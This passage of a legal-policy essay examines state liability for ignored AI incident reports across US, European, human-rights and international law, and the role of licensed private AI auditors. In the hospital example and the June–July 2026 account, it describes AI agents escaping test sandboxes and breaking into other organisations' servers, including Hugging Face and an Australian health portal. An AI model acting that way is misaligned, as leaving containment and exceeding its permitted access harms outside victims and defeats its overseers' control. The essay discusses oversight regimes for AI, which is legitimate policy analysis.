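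A trial judge dismissed the survivors' and families' claims, but in *Sanders v. United States* (2019) the Fourth Circuit revived those about the examiner's work. The FBI's standard procedures prescribed the steps she had to take, and the claimants alleged that she had missed some, so the judges saw no policy choice to protect. They did protect the FBI's decision not to give examiners access to a larger crime database, because that was a choice about how to run the system. The government settled in October 2021 for $88 million.

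The three settlements total $360 million, which suggests that the government's lawyers took the claims seriously. But settlements set no legal precedent, and the government may have settled either because it expected to lose or because it did not want to spend years in court fighting bereaved parents. *Sanders* binds the trial courts in its region on the scope of the exception, but it did not decide that the government was liable. The best precedent is probably the less famous vaccine litigation, in which an appeals court upheld an award. However, the agency in that case had approved the product that did the harm, which an office that ignores a report has not done, so the precedent is weaker for this purpose.

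### How the rules differ in California, New York and Illinois

A claim against California's Office of Emergency Services would fall under the state's Government Claims Act, which makes public bodies liable only where a statute provides for it. One such provision, section 815.6, makes a public body liable if an enactment imposes a mandatory duty on it, the duty is meant to protect against a particular kind of injury, and the breach causes an injury of that kind. The body is not liable if it shows that it used reasonable diligence to carry out the duty. California, where most frontier developers are based, has therefore already enacted nearly the same rule that supporters of damages defend.

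In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the California Supreme Court let an injured worker sue a county under this section. California law required counties to make building permit applicants prove they had insurance for injured workers. Marin County issued a permit without this proof, and the worker was then hurt on the job and found that his employer had no insurance. The Act gives public bodies immunity for licensing decisions, but the court held that this immunity covers only decisions in which officials have a choice. Its reasoning closely resembles that of *Berkovitz*, decided eleven years later.

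Other parts of the Act are less helpful to claimants. A public body is not liable for failing to enforce a law, and courts have applied the immunity for safety inspections of other people's property even where the law required an inspection. The word "shall" does not necessarily create a mandatory duty either. In *Haggis v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that an obligation to perform a function is not mandatory if the function itself calls for discretion. An office that must "review" reports would no doubt cite that rule, though opening a report calls for very little discretion.

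*Guzman v. County of Monterey* (2009) is the closest California case to one about an ignored incident report. Residents of a mobile-home park sued after drinking contaminated water. They argued that once the county learned from test results that a system's water was unsafe, it had to make the operator warn its customers. The California Supreme Court found no such duty, because no provision clearly imposed one and the court would not infer one. After this decision, a claimant is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a duty to review incident reports includes a duty to act on them.

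Claims are harder still to win in New York. People can sue the state in its Court of Claims, but anyone who alleges negligence in a governmental function must show that the state owed them a special duty. Even then, the state has a defence if its employees were exercising discretion.

The usual test for a special duty comes from *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987). A police lieutenant had assured Joseph Cuffy that officers would do something about his violent downstairs neighbours "first thing in the morning". The neighbours attacked the family the following evening. To win, the family needed to show that the police had promised to act for them, knew that inaction could lead to harm, had dealt with them directly, and had given them reason to rely on the promise. They failed to show reliance. By midday Mrs Cuffy could see that no officer had come, so the court concluded that the family was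 no longer staying at home because of the promise. A stranger harmed by an AI agent would have a weaker claim than the Cuffys, having received no promise at all.

In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), a baby suffered a brain injury at a home day-care whose registration the city had renewed despite earlier complaints. New York's highest court held that the city could be liable, even for a mistake involving no discretion, only if it owed the claimant a special duty. The court found no such duty in the licensing statute because the legislature had not meant to let private people sue under it. Marin County, by contrast, lost on quite similar facts. *McLean* also makes the RAISE Act's clause against private lawsuits more important, because that clause probably prevents a claimant from basing a special duty on the duty to review reports.

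A New York claimant has one other route, because a public body can also owe a special duty if it takes direct control in the face of a known and blatant danger. In *Ferreira v. City of Binghamton* (2022), a police officer shot an unarmed man during a raid on a home. The court held that the man had to show a special duty even though the police themselves had injured him, but that officers who plan such a raid can owe one to the people inside. An AI office might come within this rule if it took charge of a developer's response to an escaped agent, but almost certainly not if it had only received a report.

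The Illinois Supreme Court abolished the local version of the special duty rule in 2016, in a case about an ambulance crew that left a dying woman's house without going in. But tort claims against the state itself go to the Illinois Court of Claims, which can generally award no more than $2 million.

### Damages for breaking EU law

EU law has its own remedy for people whom a public body harms by breaking an EU rule. The Court of Justice created it in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy failed to guarantee the unpaid wages of workers whose employers had gone bankrupt, as a directive required. *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), brought by a French brewery that German beer rules had shut out of Germany, settled the conditions:

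1. the rule is meant to give rights to individuals;
2. the breach is sufficiently serious;
3. the breach directly caused the claimant's loss.

A breach is serious enough if the state "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion. Judges look at how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left, and whether the mistake was deliberate or excusable. Where the state had little or no discretion, breaking the rule can be enough in itself. The Court took that approach in *Hedley Lomas* (1996), after Britain refused a licence to export live sheep to Spain without evidence that the Spanish slaughterhouse was breaking EU welfare rules.

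A claim over the AI Office's conduct would rest on Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to pay for damage its institutions cause, under principles common to the member states' laws. In *Bergaderm* (2000), a French maker of sun oil challenged a Commission restriction on one of its ingredients. The company lost, but the Court held that essentially the same conditions for liability apply to EU institutions as to member states. The clarity of a duty therefore matters as much in a claim against the Commission as in one against a member state.

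The AI Act's seven-day rule for high-risk systems leaves an authority no discretion over timing, so a missed deadline could well count as a sufficiently serious breach. The condition that the rule must give rights to individuals is harder to meet, and Peter Paul's claim over his failed bank failed on it. The Court applied it strictly again in *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique* (2022). A resident of the Paris area said polluted air had damaged his health, and relied on EU limits that France had been breaching for years. The Court held that the limits protected the public in general and gave him no right to damages.

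When an authority ignores a report about a high-risk system under the AI Act, most of the resulting harm falls on the next victim, whom nobody could have named when the report arrived. Her position is close to that of the man in Paris. She could argue that the Act's reporting rule is more personal than a limit on air pollution, because a report typically concerns harm to a particular patient or worker, but the report she relies on concerns harm to someone else.

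EU law sets a minimum, and member states can go further. In 2004 France's highest administrative court held the state liable for being slow to study the dangers of asbestos and protect workers from it.

### Whether this approach rewards vague drafting

If only clear duties lead to damages, a legislature that fears lawsuits has a reason to write vague laws. In *Berkovitz*, the rules that required test data exposed the government to a suit, while the looser rules on releasing lots would have protected it if not for an alleged policy of testing every lot. Officials could give their staff fewer firm instructions for the same reason.

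This argument has some merit, as Germany's 1984 amendment on bank supervision suggests. The American evidence is less clear. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, Congress tightened federal agencies' reporting duties in the Fix NICS Act of March 2018, even though lawsuits were clearly coming. But it acted more than three years before Judge Rodriguez found the government liable, so the Act is weak evidence of how legislators behave once the government has to pay damages.

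The objection is weaker against the agencies, because a busy office cannot work without firm instructions. An organisation that takes 2,000 calls a day has to tell its staff which ones to forward. In their lawsuits, the Parkland families relied on the FBI's protocols and the Charleston families on its standard procedures. If the FBI had withdrawn both to avoid being sued, its staff would have made more mistakes, and its director would have had to explain why. An agency might still leave the riskiest decisions to its staff's judgment, and the exception would then protect it from liability.

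Vague wording also protects an agency less if it has invited people to rely on it. The statute in *Indian Towing* allowed but did not require the Coast Guard to run lighthouses, and the government still lost. An agency that tells hospitals it will warn them of dangerous AI agents could owe them a duty even if its statute provides only that it "may" act.

The most persuasive reply builds on what Motz said about the polio regulations. Officials who think a duty unwise can ask for it to be changed, and legislators who do not want to pay for breaches can vote to replace "shall" with "may". They would have to do so in public, where they would probably be asked why a safety office should be free to leave danger reports unread. That is more honest than keeping a firm duty in law and refusing any remedy when officials ignore it. But under this argument, a state that never adopts a specific duty owes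 no damages, however many people its inaction harms, so some lawyers look for a duty that legislatures cannot remove by redrafting.

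## The case that states owe people protection from dangerous AI

The best-developed duty of this kind comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain, Turkey and every EU member. Article 2 protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state can breach Article 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to protect people from a danger it knows about, even if the state itself kills nobody. Lawyers call this duty a positive obligation. It does not depend on an AI statute, so a state would still owe it after repealing all its reporting laws.

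No case about a dangerous AI system seems to have reached the court. Its decisions on a gunman, a rubbish tip and a mudslide are among the closest precedents, but they could apply to AI only by analogy.

### A gunman the police had heard about

Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher in London, became obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. By May 1987 the school had told the police about obscene graffiti, stolen pupil files and the teacher's change of name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Over the following months somebody burst the tyres of the family's car, smashed its windscreen and jammed their front door lock with glue. In December Paget-Lewis drove into a van carrying another pupil. The police decided to arrest him for criminal damage, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

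In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set the test it still uses to decide whether a state is responsible for failing to prevent violence by a third party. A state is responsible if its authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avert it. The court rejected the British government's proposal for a stricter test that would have required gross negligence or wilful disregard.

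The family still lost on Article 2, by seventeen votes to three. Paget-Lewis had never clearly threatened them, a psychiatrist had not found him mentally ill, and no evidence tied him to the vandalism. The majority also doubted that a search or an earlier arrest would have stopped him. The dissenters thought the warning signs were obvious, and Judge De Meyer noted that Paget-Lewis had asked the arresting officers why they had not stopped him sooner.

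The court did award Mrs Osman and Ahmet £10,000 each, because the English courts had thrown out their negligence claim without examining its merits. But in 2001 the court accepted that it had misunderstood English negligence law, so this part of the judgment is little help to a claimant who loses under the English rule on omissions.

### Hazards that officials had been warned about

Hardly any AI claim would succeed under *Osman* alone, because a report about an escaped agent will rarely identify the person the agent will hurt. The court is more generous to claimants when the danger comes from a hazardous activity or a natural hazard.

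Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in an Istanbul slum below a municipal rubbish tip. In May 1991 an expert committee reported that methane from the tip could explode, that nothing on the site would prevent this, and that the nearest homes were fifty metres away. Three of the councils that used the tip or were responsible for it applied to have the report set aside. The prime minister's environment office urged the authorities to fix the problems, but they did not. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. A month later the district council told the press that it had been expecting a disaster.

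In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court held that Article 2 applies to any activity that may put lives at risk, especially dangerous industrial ones, and that states must regulate and supervise such activities. Turkey had not done either properly, and it had not told the slum's residents about the methane. The court awarded Öneryıldız and each of his three surviving sons €33,750 for their suffering. It found a separate breach in how Turkey had punished those responsible, because a Turkish court had given two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each.

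The Russian town of Tyrnauz, in the Caucasus, relied on a dam to hold back mudslides. A mudslide damaged the dam on 20 August 1999. Ten days later the head of the Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored such hazards, called for emergency repairs and an early warning system, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*. The institute repeated its warnings in 2000, but nobody repaired the dam or set up the warning system. That July, a series of mudslides killed at least eight people.

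The court found a breach of Article 2 even though it allowed Russia a "broad margin of appreciation", or latitude, in choosing how to protect people. It awarded six people a total of €85,000, including €30,000 to Khalimat Budayeva, whose husband had died, according to Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008). But it refused to hold Russia responsible for the ruined homes, because it was unclear that a repaired dam or a warning would have saved them. A company such as Hugging Face, which lost time and money but no lives, would probably also struggle to show that government action would have prevented its losses.

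The Mountain Institute is the closest thing in these cases to an AI monitor. It warned the state of the danger, and its letters helped to prove that the state had known. If Britain's AI Security Institute warned ministers about a model and they ignored the warning, it could be the best evidence against them.

### Risks to a whole population

Two recent judgments extend positive obligations to slower and more widespread dangers. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland knew heatwaves endangered them but was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland had set no overall carbon budget and had missed its own 2020 emissions target. The court found a breach of Article 8, which protects private and family life. The association sought no damages and received €80,000 towards its costs. Four women who had also sued individually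 failed because climate change had not affected them severely enough.

The other judgment, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), concerned the *Terra dei Fuochi* ("Land of Fires") near Naples, where criminal groups had buried and burned waste for decades. About 2.9 million people live there, according to the court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi* (2025). Italian parliamentary inquiries had described the dumping since the 1990s. Yet the state was slow to clean up and did too little to punish offenders, screen people for illness and inform residents, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life*.

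All the judges found a breach of Article 2. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had made any one of them ill, an approach that the legal scholar Corina Heri (2025) calls "risk-based". The court postponed its decision on damages and gave Italy two years, until 30 April 2027, to draw up a strategy, inform the public and set up an independent body to monitor progress.

That last measure supports the argument that failing to monitor AI at all can be a wrong. But the judges ordered it after decades of documented pollution, and the case for a similar order would be much less obvious for a new technology that has not yet killed people on that scale.

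### An incident report that names no victim

Suppose the unread report in the hospital example had gone to a British office. The developer reported that agents in an internal test kept escaping and breaking into other companies' servers, but it could not predict whose servers would be next.

The patient's family would lose under *Osman*, because nobody could have known that she in particular was in danger. They would instead rely on *Öneryıldız* and argue that frontier AI is a dangerous activity which the state knew it had to supervise. The government would reply that the people living below the rubbish tip in that case were a small group in a known place, while an AI agent can attack almost any computer in the world.

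Two other judgments help the family. In a case about the war in Chechnya, the court held Russia responsible after landmines near a village killed two men and injured a third. The authorities had not marked off the mined area or properly warned the villagers, according to SRJI (2008), a group that represents victims of abuses in the Caucasus. No official could have predicted who would step on a mine. *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020) concerned a student who had posted videos of himself shooting. The police interviewed him but let him keep his pistol, and he killed ten people at his college the next day. The court accepted that the police had not known of a real and immediate risk to anyone in particular, but held that they should have taken the pistol as a precaution, which would have burdened the student very little.

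*Kotilainen* is perhaps the best precedent for an AI case, because pausing a test run is a similarly modest precaution. But the case helps the family only if the state has the power to order a pause, and Britain's institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. The family would therefore have to argue that Britain should have given someone that power, as *Öneryıldız* suggests for sufficiently dangerous activities.

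The office could hardly avoid responsibility by saying it had not read the report, since the test covers what officials ought to have known. What a state ought to know is harder to decide if it never asked developers for reports. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that the court's answer depends partly on how heavy a burden the duty would put on the state and whether the state's inaction led to the harm. On that approach, a state should know what is in the reports it has received, but need not know everything in a developer's logs.

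A report that AI agents had disrupted one hospital would probably be enough to require some action, at least a warning to other hospitals. A report that agents had left their sandbox probably would not be enough by itself, because a court would want some reason to think that lives were in danger.

### How far the duty goes, and what it is worth

The judges in *Osman* refused to read Article 2 as placing "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and accepted that police forces have to set priorities. An office that received two hundred reports and, for sensible reasons, ranked one of them too low would therefore have a good defence. States also have wide latitude over how they protect people, though in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the court gave Switzerland much less latitude over whether to protect them. The same approach to AI might oblige a state to have some working system of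 supervision but leave it free to choose between licences, audits and shutdown powers.

The duty normally protects only people on the state's own territory. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the court refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. By the same reasoning, a patient in Lisbon could not sue Ireland in Strasbourg over a report that an office in Dublin had ignored. The EU has a further gap because reports about frontier models go mainly to its AI Office. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can sue the office in Strasbourg, and a member state could argue that it did not know what the office had not shared with it.

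Claimants must normally go through their national courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights. In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets them sue a public body for breaching the Convention, even where they have no claim in negligence. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court upheld awards of £22,250 and £19,000 to two women whom the taxi driver John Worboys had attacked, because the police had investigated his crimes so badly. These sums are small compared with the American settlements over mass shootings, so a Convention claim is more useful for establishing that a state did wrong than for compensating the victim.

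Large groups can have trouble getting a hearing. In the Italian case, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints from associations and from people who lived outside the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected. People at risk from an AI agent might live anywhere, so they could not use such a list to show that they were potential victims.

### Why the United States Constitution does not help

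In the United States, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) is an obstacle to the same argument. County social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, and a caseworker had recorded suspicious injuries on her visits. They left him with his father, who beat him so badly at age four that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated his constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life or liberty without due process of law, but in general it does not require the state to protect people from one another. Courts make an exception for people in custody, and many lower courts make another for dangers that officials created or made worse.

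*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) involved something closer to a broken duty to act. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, who took their three daughters in June 1999. She contacted the police repeatedly that evening and night, but they did nothing useful, and he murdered the girls. Colorado law said that officers "shall" arrest someone who breaks such an order, but the Supreme Court held by seven to two that she had no constitutional entitlement to have the police enforce it. The majority reasoned that a long tradition of police discretion survived even apparently mandatory wording. The words "shall review" in an AI statute are therefore very unlikely to create a constitutional right.

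Gonzales then took her case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In 2011 the commission found that the United States had violated her rights and her daughters', and recommended compensation, but it could not compel payment. So the right that the third view relies on has some support in the Americas, but U.S. courts will not enforce it. Victims in the United States can bring only the negligence claims that states and Congress allow.

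### What one country owes another

An AI agent can easily cause damage in a country whose government has no control over the developer. For such cases, international law has a separate set of duties that states owe to one another.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court never established who had laid them. The judges inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch it kept on the strait, since control of its waters was not enough to prove that it knew. They ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, and the two countries settled in 1992 for $2 million.

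The *Corfu Channel* judgment is the classic authority for the rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers usually call this a duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable effort, not a guaranteed result. A government is not normally responsible for what a private company does, so a foreign state would have to complain about the government's own failure to prevent the harm or warn of it.

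The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed duties in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. A state should authorise hazardous activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify countries that might be harmed. In an emergency, it should warn them without delay. The articles are not a treaty, although parts reflect existing law. They cover only significant harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". That might include an AI agent shutting down a hospital's ventilators, but probably not one copying files.

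Governments have accepted a firmer duty to warn for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for more than two days, and a Swedish power station detected the radiation first. By September, states had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to tell others "forthwith" about an accident that may send significant radiation across a border, and to give its time, place and nature. It does not provide for compensation. No similar treaty exists for AI, but one would be useful, since Hugging Face, like the Swedes, learned of someone else's accident from its own alarms.

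The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the most recent support for a broad duty. The judges unanimously found that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, which includes regulating private companies. A state that breaches this duty may owe reparation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but its reasoning about private emitters would apply quite naturally to private AI developers.

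### An agent that crosses a border

If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was running on American servers, Australia would have to show that the American government knew, or must have known, what was happening, because it could not treat OpenAI's conduct as that of the United States. Albania's lookouts could see the Corfu Channel, but OpenAI's logs were private, and nothing suggests that American officials knew of the breach when it occurred in June.

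The claim would be stronger for a later attack. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, the US government could no longer say it didn't know such agents could escape. If OpenAI had told a federal agency about the Australian breach when the company recorded it in August, and the agency had not told Australia, *Corfu Channel* would give Australia a good argument that the United States should have done so.

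Even then, some governments doubt that due diligence is binding in cyberspace. In 2015 UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific legal rule. Experts who do accept a rule generally apply it only when the consequences are serious. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, so the incident may not meet that threshold.

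Australia would also need a court that could hear its claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Any compensation would go to the Australian government, which would not automatically have to share it with the people affected. These duties are therefore of little use to individual victims seeking money, and matter more as a reason for one government to warn another.

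One problem with the rule on knowledge is that a government can more easily plead ignorance if it collects no incident reports. The duty to assess hazardous activities in advance partly addresses this. It is hard to call a state diligent if it hosts frontier developers and makes no attempt to learn what their agents do. But no international court has yet applied that argument to AI.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

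One treaty deals with AI directly. The Council of Europe (2024), the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It would require each state to adopt measures to identify and prevent AI's risks to human rights, including "monitoring for risks and adverse impacts". States would also have to set up oversight bodies with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This commitment is more definite than the EU's to its own AI Office, whose resources depend on the budget.

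The convention generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, but it sensibly covers tests that could interfere with human rights. An internal test run whose agents could reach a hospital's network might well be covered. States would have to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including about risks that arise in research. This is weaker than the nuclear duty to notify "forthwith". The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

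The treaty would give victims little in the way of a new claim. States must provide effective remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and those obligations come from the Convention on Human Rights and similar treaties. There is no AI court, and states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A conference of the member states would discuss problems and receive periodic reports.

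The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It therefore cannot take effect before February 2027. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act, so ratification alone will not fill the gaps in that Act.

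## The case for relying on licensed private monitors

A government can accept a duty to protect people from dangerous AI and still doubt that its own officials should monitor developers. On the fourth view, governments have too few experts and move too slowly to follow what happens inside a frontier developer, so they should license private monitors to do it and limit their own officials to checking the monitors. If something went wrong, the monitor would normally bear more responsibility than the state.

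### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. The government would set objectives and require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting those objectives. If the objective were that agents in a test must never reach outside computers, one regulator might inspect a developer's sandbox every week, while another might install software that cuts the connection when an agent tries to leave. Officials would not need to understand either method, because they would count the escapes and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many.

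Officials can compare monitors by counting escapes, which are fairly common and mostly do limited damage, but they can't wait for a few catastrophes to happen before deciding which monitor is best. For catastrophes, they would have to judge the monitors' methods in advance, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme is supposed to let them do without.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers who submitted to oversight by a licensed private body would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, an advocacy group, has campaigned for a similar scheme, in which the government would authorise a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO's approval would create a presumption that a company had met a heightened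 standard of care. Fathom's speaker at an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* argued that traditional regulation is too slow and lacks the technical capacity to keep up with AI.

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to hire a monitor, while Ball and Fathom would encourage them to do so by offering protection from lawsuits. People whose claims failed because of that protection would have to bear their own losses.

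Governments could instead hire more experts of their own. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER bill, objects that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market to attract former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans, who would build track records. He reasons that no developer wants a monitor known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But a developer might welcome a monitor that was quick, cheap and undemanding. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep monitors from being too lenient, so his argument depends on how well the government supervises them.

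### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The reward for certification would have been a complete defence if the product injured someone or damaged property, against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates how shielding developers from liability could have affected victims. In its example, a company puts a certified AI application in its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and deploys the vehicles anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't sue the company or the developer, and the committee's staff suggested that the only party left to sue might be the Attorney General, who had designated the careless certifier.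 The shield would therefore have given victims a new reason to sue the state.

The staff also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom had told them that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Fathom's interest in becoming a certifier is a good reason for somebody else to write the licensing rules, though it does not make its argument wrong.

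Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed that spring to weaken the shield. Under the change, courts would only have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, and a claimant could have rebutted this with evidence. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes amendments that replaced it with a milder clause about audits.

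Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of a model to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm the model caused. If an agent disabled a hospital's records system and a patient died, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the patient's family could reply that the auditor never looked at the sandbox. The law may not change much, because courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

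The law also disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system or model, and requires the Government Operations Agency to post a prominent notice saying so on its website. The notice would help California if a victim argued, like the tug owners in the lighthouse case, that people had relied on a public service. But the notice doesn't cover IVOs, and when the agency designates one, it tells the public that the organisation has "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. Someone harmed after an incompetent audit might argue that the state had vouched for the auditor. California would probably answer that it is immune for discretionary licensing decisions, and that defence should succeed unless the agency had skipped a step the law required.

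### What remains voluntary in California

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. But from 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar anyone in California from selling or conducting certain AI audits without registering with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These audits cover the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. IVO status is an optional further credential.

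An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature, but only on matters such as its own methods, governance and funding. SB 813 would not require it to tell the Office of Emergency Services if it found that a client's agents kept escaping. The law therefore does little to give the public monitor the information it is said to lack.

Newsom sped up the timetable nine days after signing. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and gives the agency until 1 December 2027 to start work on the auditor registry. The order leaves audits voluntary. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the state, so a victim could not sue the agency for missing one of the new dates.

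The order also asked for expert advice on tougher rules, and Hadfield was one of the four experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their November recommendations are much closer to her original proposal than SB 813 is. The state would set baseline standards and require outside testing, and licensed IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. All of these measures need legislation.

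### Laws that would make developers hire a monitor

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER bill would introduce two kinds nationally.

| Law | Which developers must hire a monitor? | What does the monitor check? | What does the government get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | None | The risks of an AI system or model | A yearly report on the monitor's own methods and funding |
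| Illinois, SB 315 | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, from 2028 | Whether the developer has complied with the act | Access to the audit reports |
| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | A redacted copy of the yearly report |
| FRONTIER bill, IVO assessment | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer's safety practices are good enough | The full report, at least every six months |

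A compliance audit can miss the most important problem, a weak safety framework, because a developer passes if it follows its framework faithfully. King compares this to a professor who glances at an essay to check that it is complete and on topic, which takes far less work than judging its argument. Illinois's auditors will at least see everything reasonably necessary for their work and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

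The FRONTIER bill's IVOs would have to judge the argument. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Each very large developer would then choose a licensed IVO and give it access on request to any unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The House text expressly extends this access to models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

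The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have fourteen days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the IVO would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. An imminent catastrophic risk would have to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

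If these rules had applied in June 2026, and OpenAI's monitor had seen the alert of 27 June and changed its assessment that day, its supplementary report would have been due by 4 July. If the monitor had used the whole week, OpenAI would have had until 11 July, the day the agents started breaking into Hugging Face, to describe its response. A telephone call from the monitor might have helped more than the formal procedure. The monitor would also have had to ask for the logs, because the bill gives it access on request but does not require developers to disclose problems unprompted. The alert might not have changed the monitor's assessment, since the bill is concerned only with catastrophic risks.

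An IVO would lose its licence if the Under Secretary found any of the following:

- its plan was materially misleading;
- it had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it was no longer independent of the industry;
- its methods had become obsolete;
- it had broken its obligations under the bill;
- a model it had verified did not meet the bill's safety standard.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This rewards monitors for reporting problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences, and officials could easily miss a serious warning among many trivial ones.

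### What evaluators see today

Private evaluators already examine frontier models, mostly because developers let them. Even the best of these assessments use less confidential information than audits in more established industries. No American law currently requires a developer to open its records to an evaluator, so a company with something to hide can share very little.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 for a law that would entitle evaluators to see a developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would leave them largely free to publish their concerns. If confidential records showed that a developer's safeguards were weaker than its public report suggested, an evaluator could publish that conclusion, whereas a government office that had read only the public report would probably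 overestimate the safeguards. But a legislature could give a government office the same access, so this supports opening the records more than it supports relying on private monitors.

Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with developers so that developers will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. An evaluator that falls out with a developer could lose access to its next model as well as fees.

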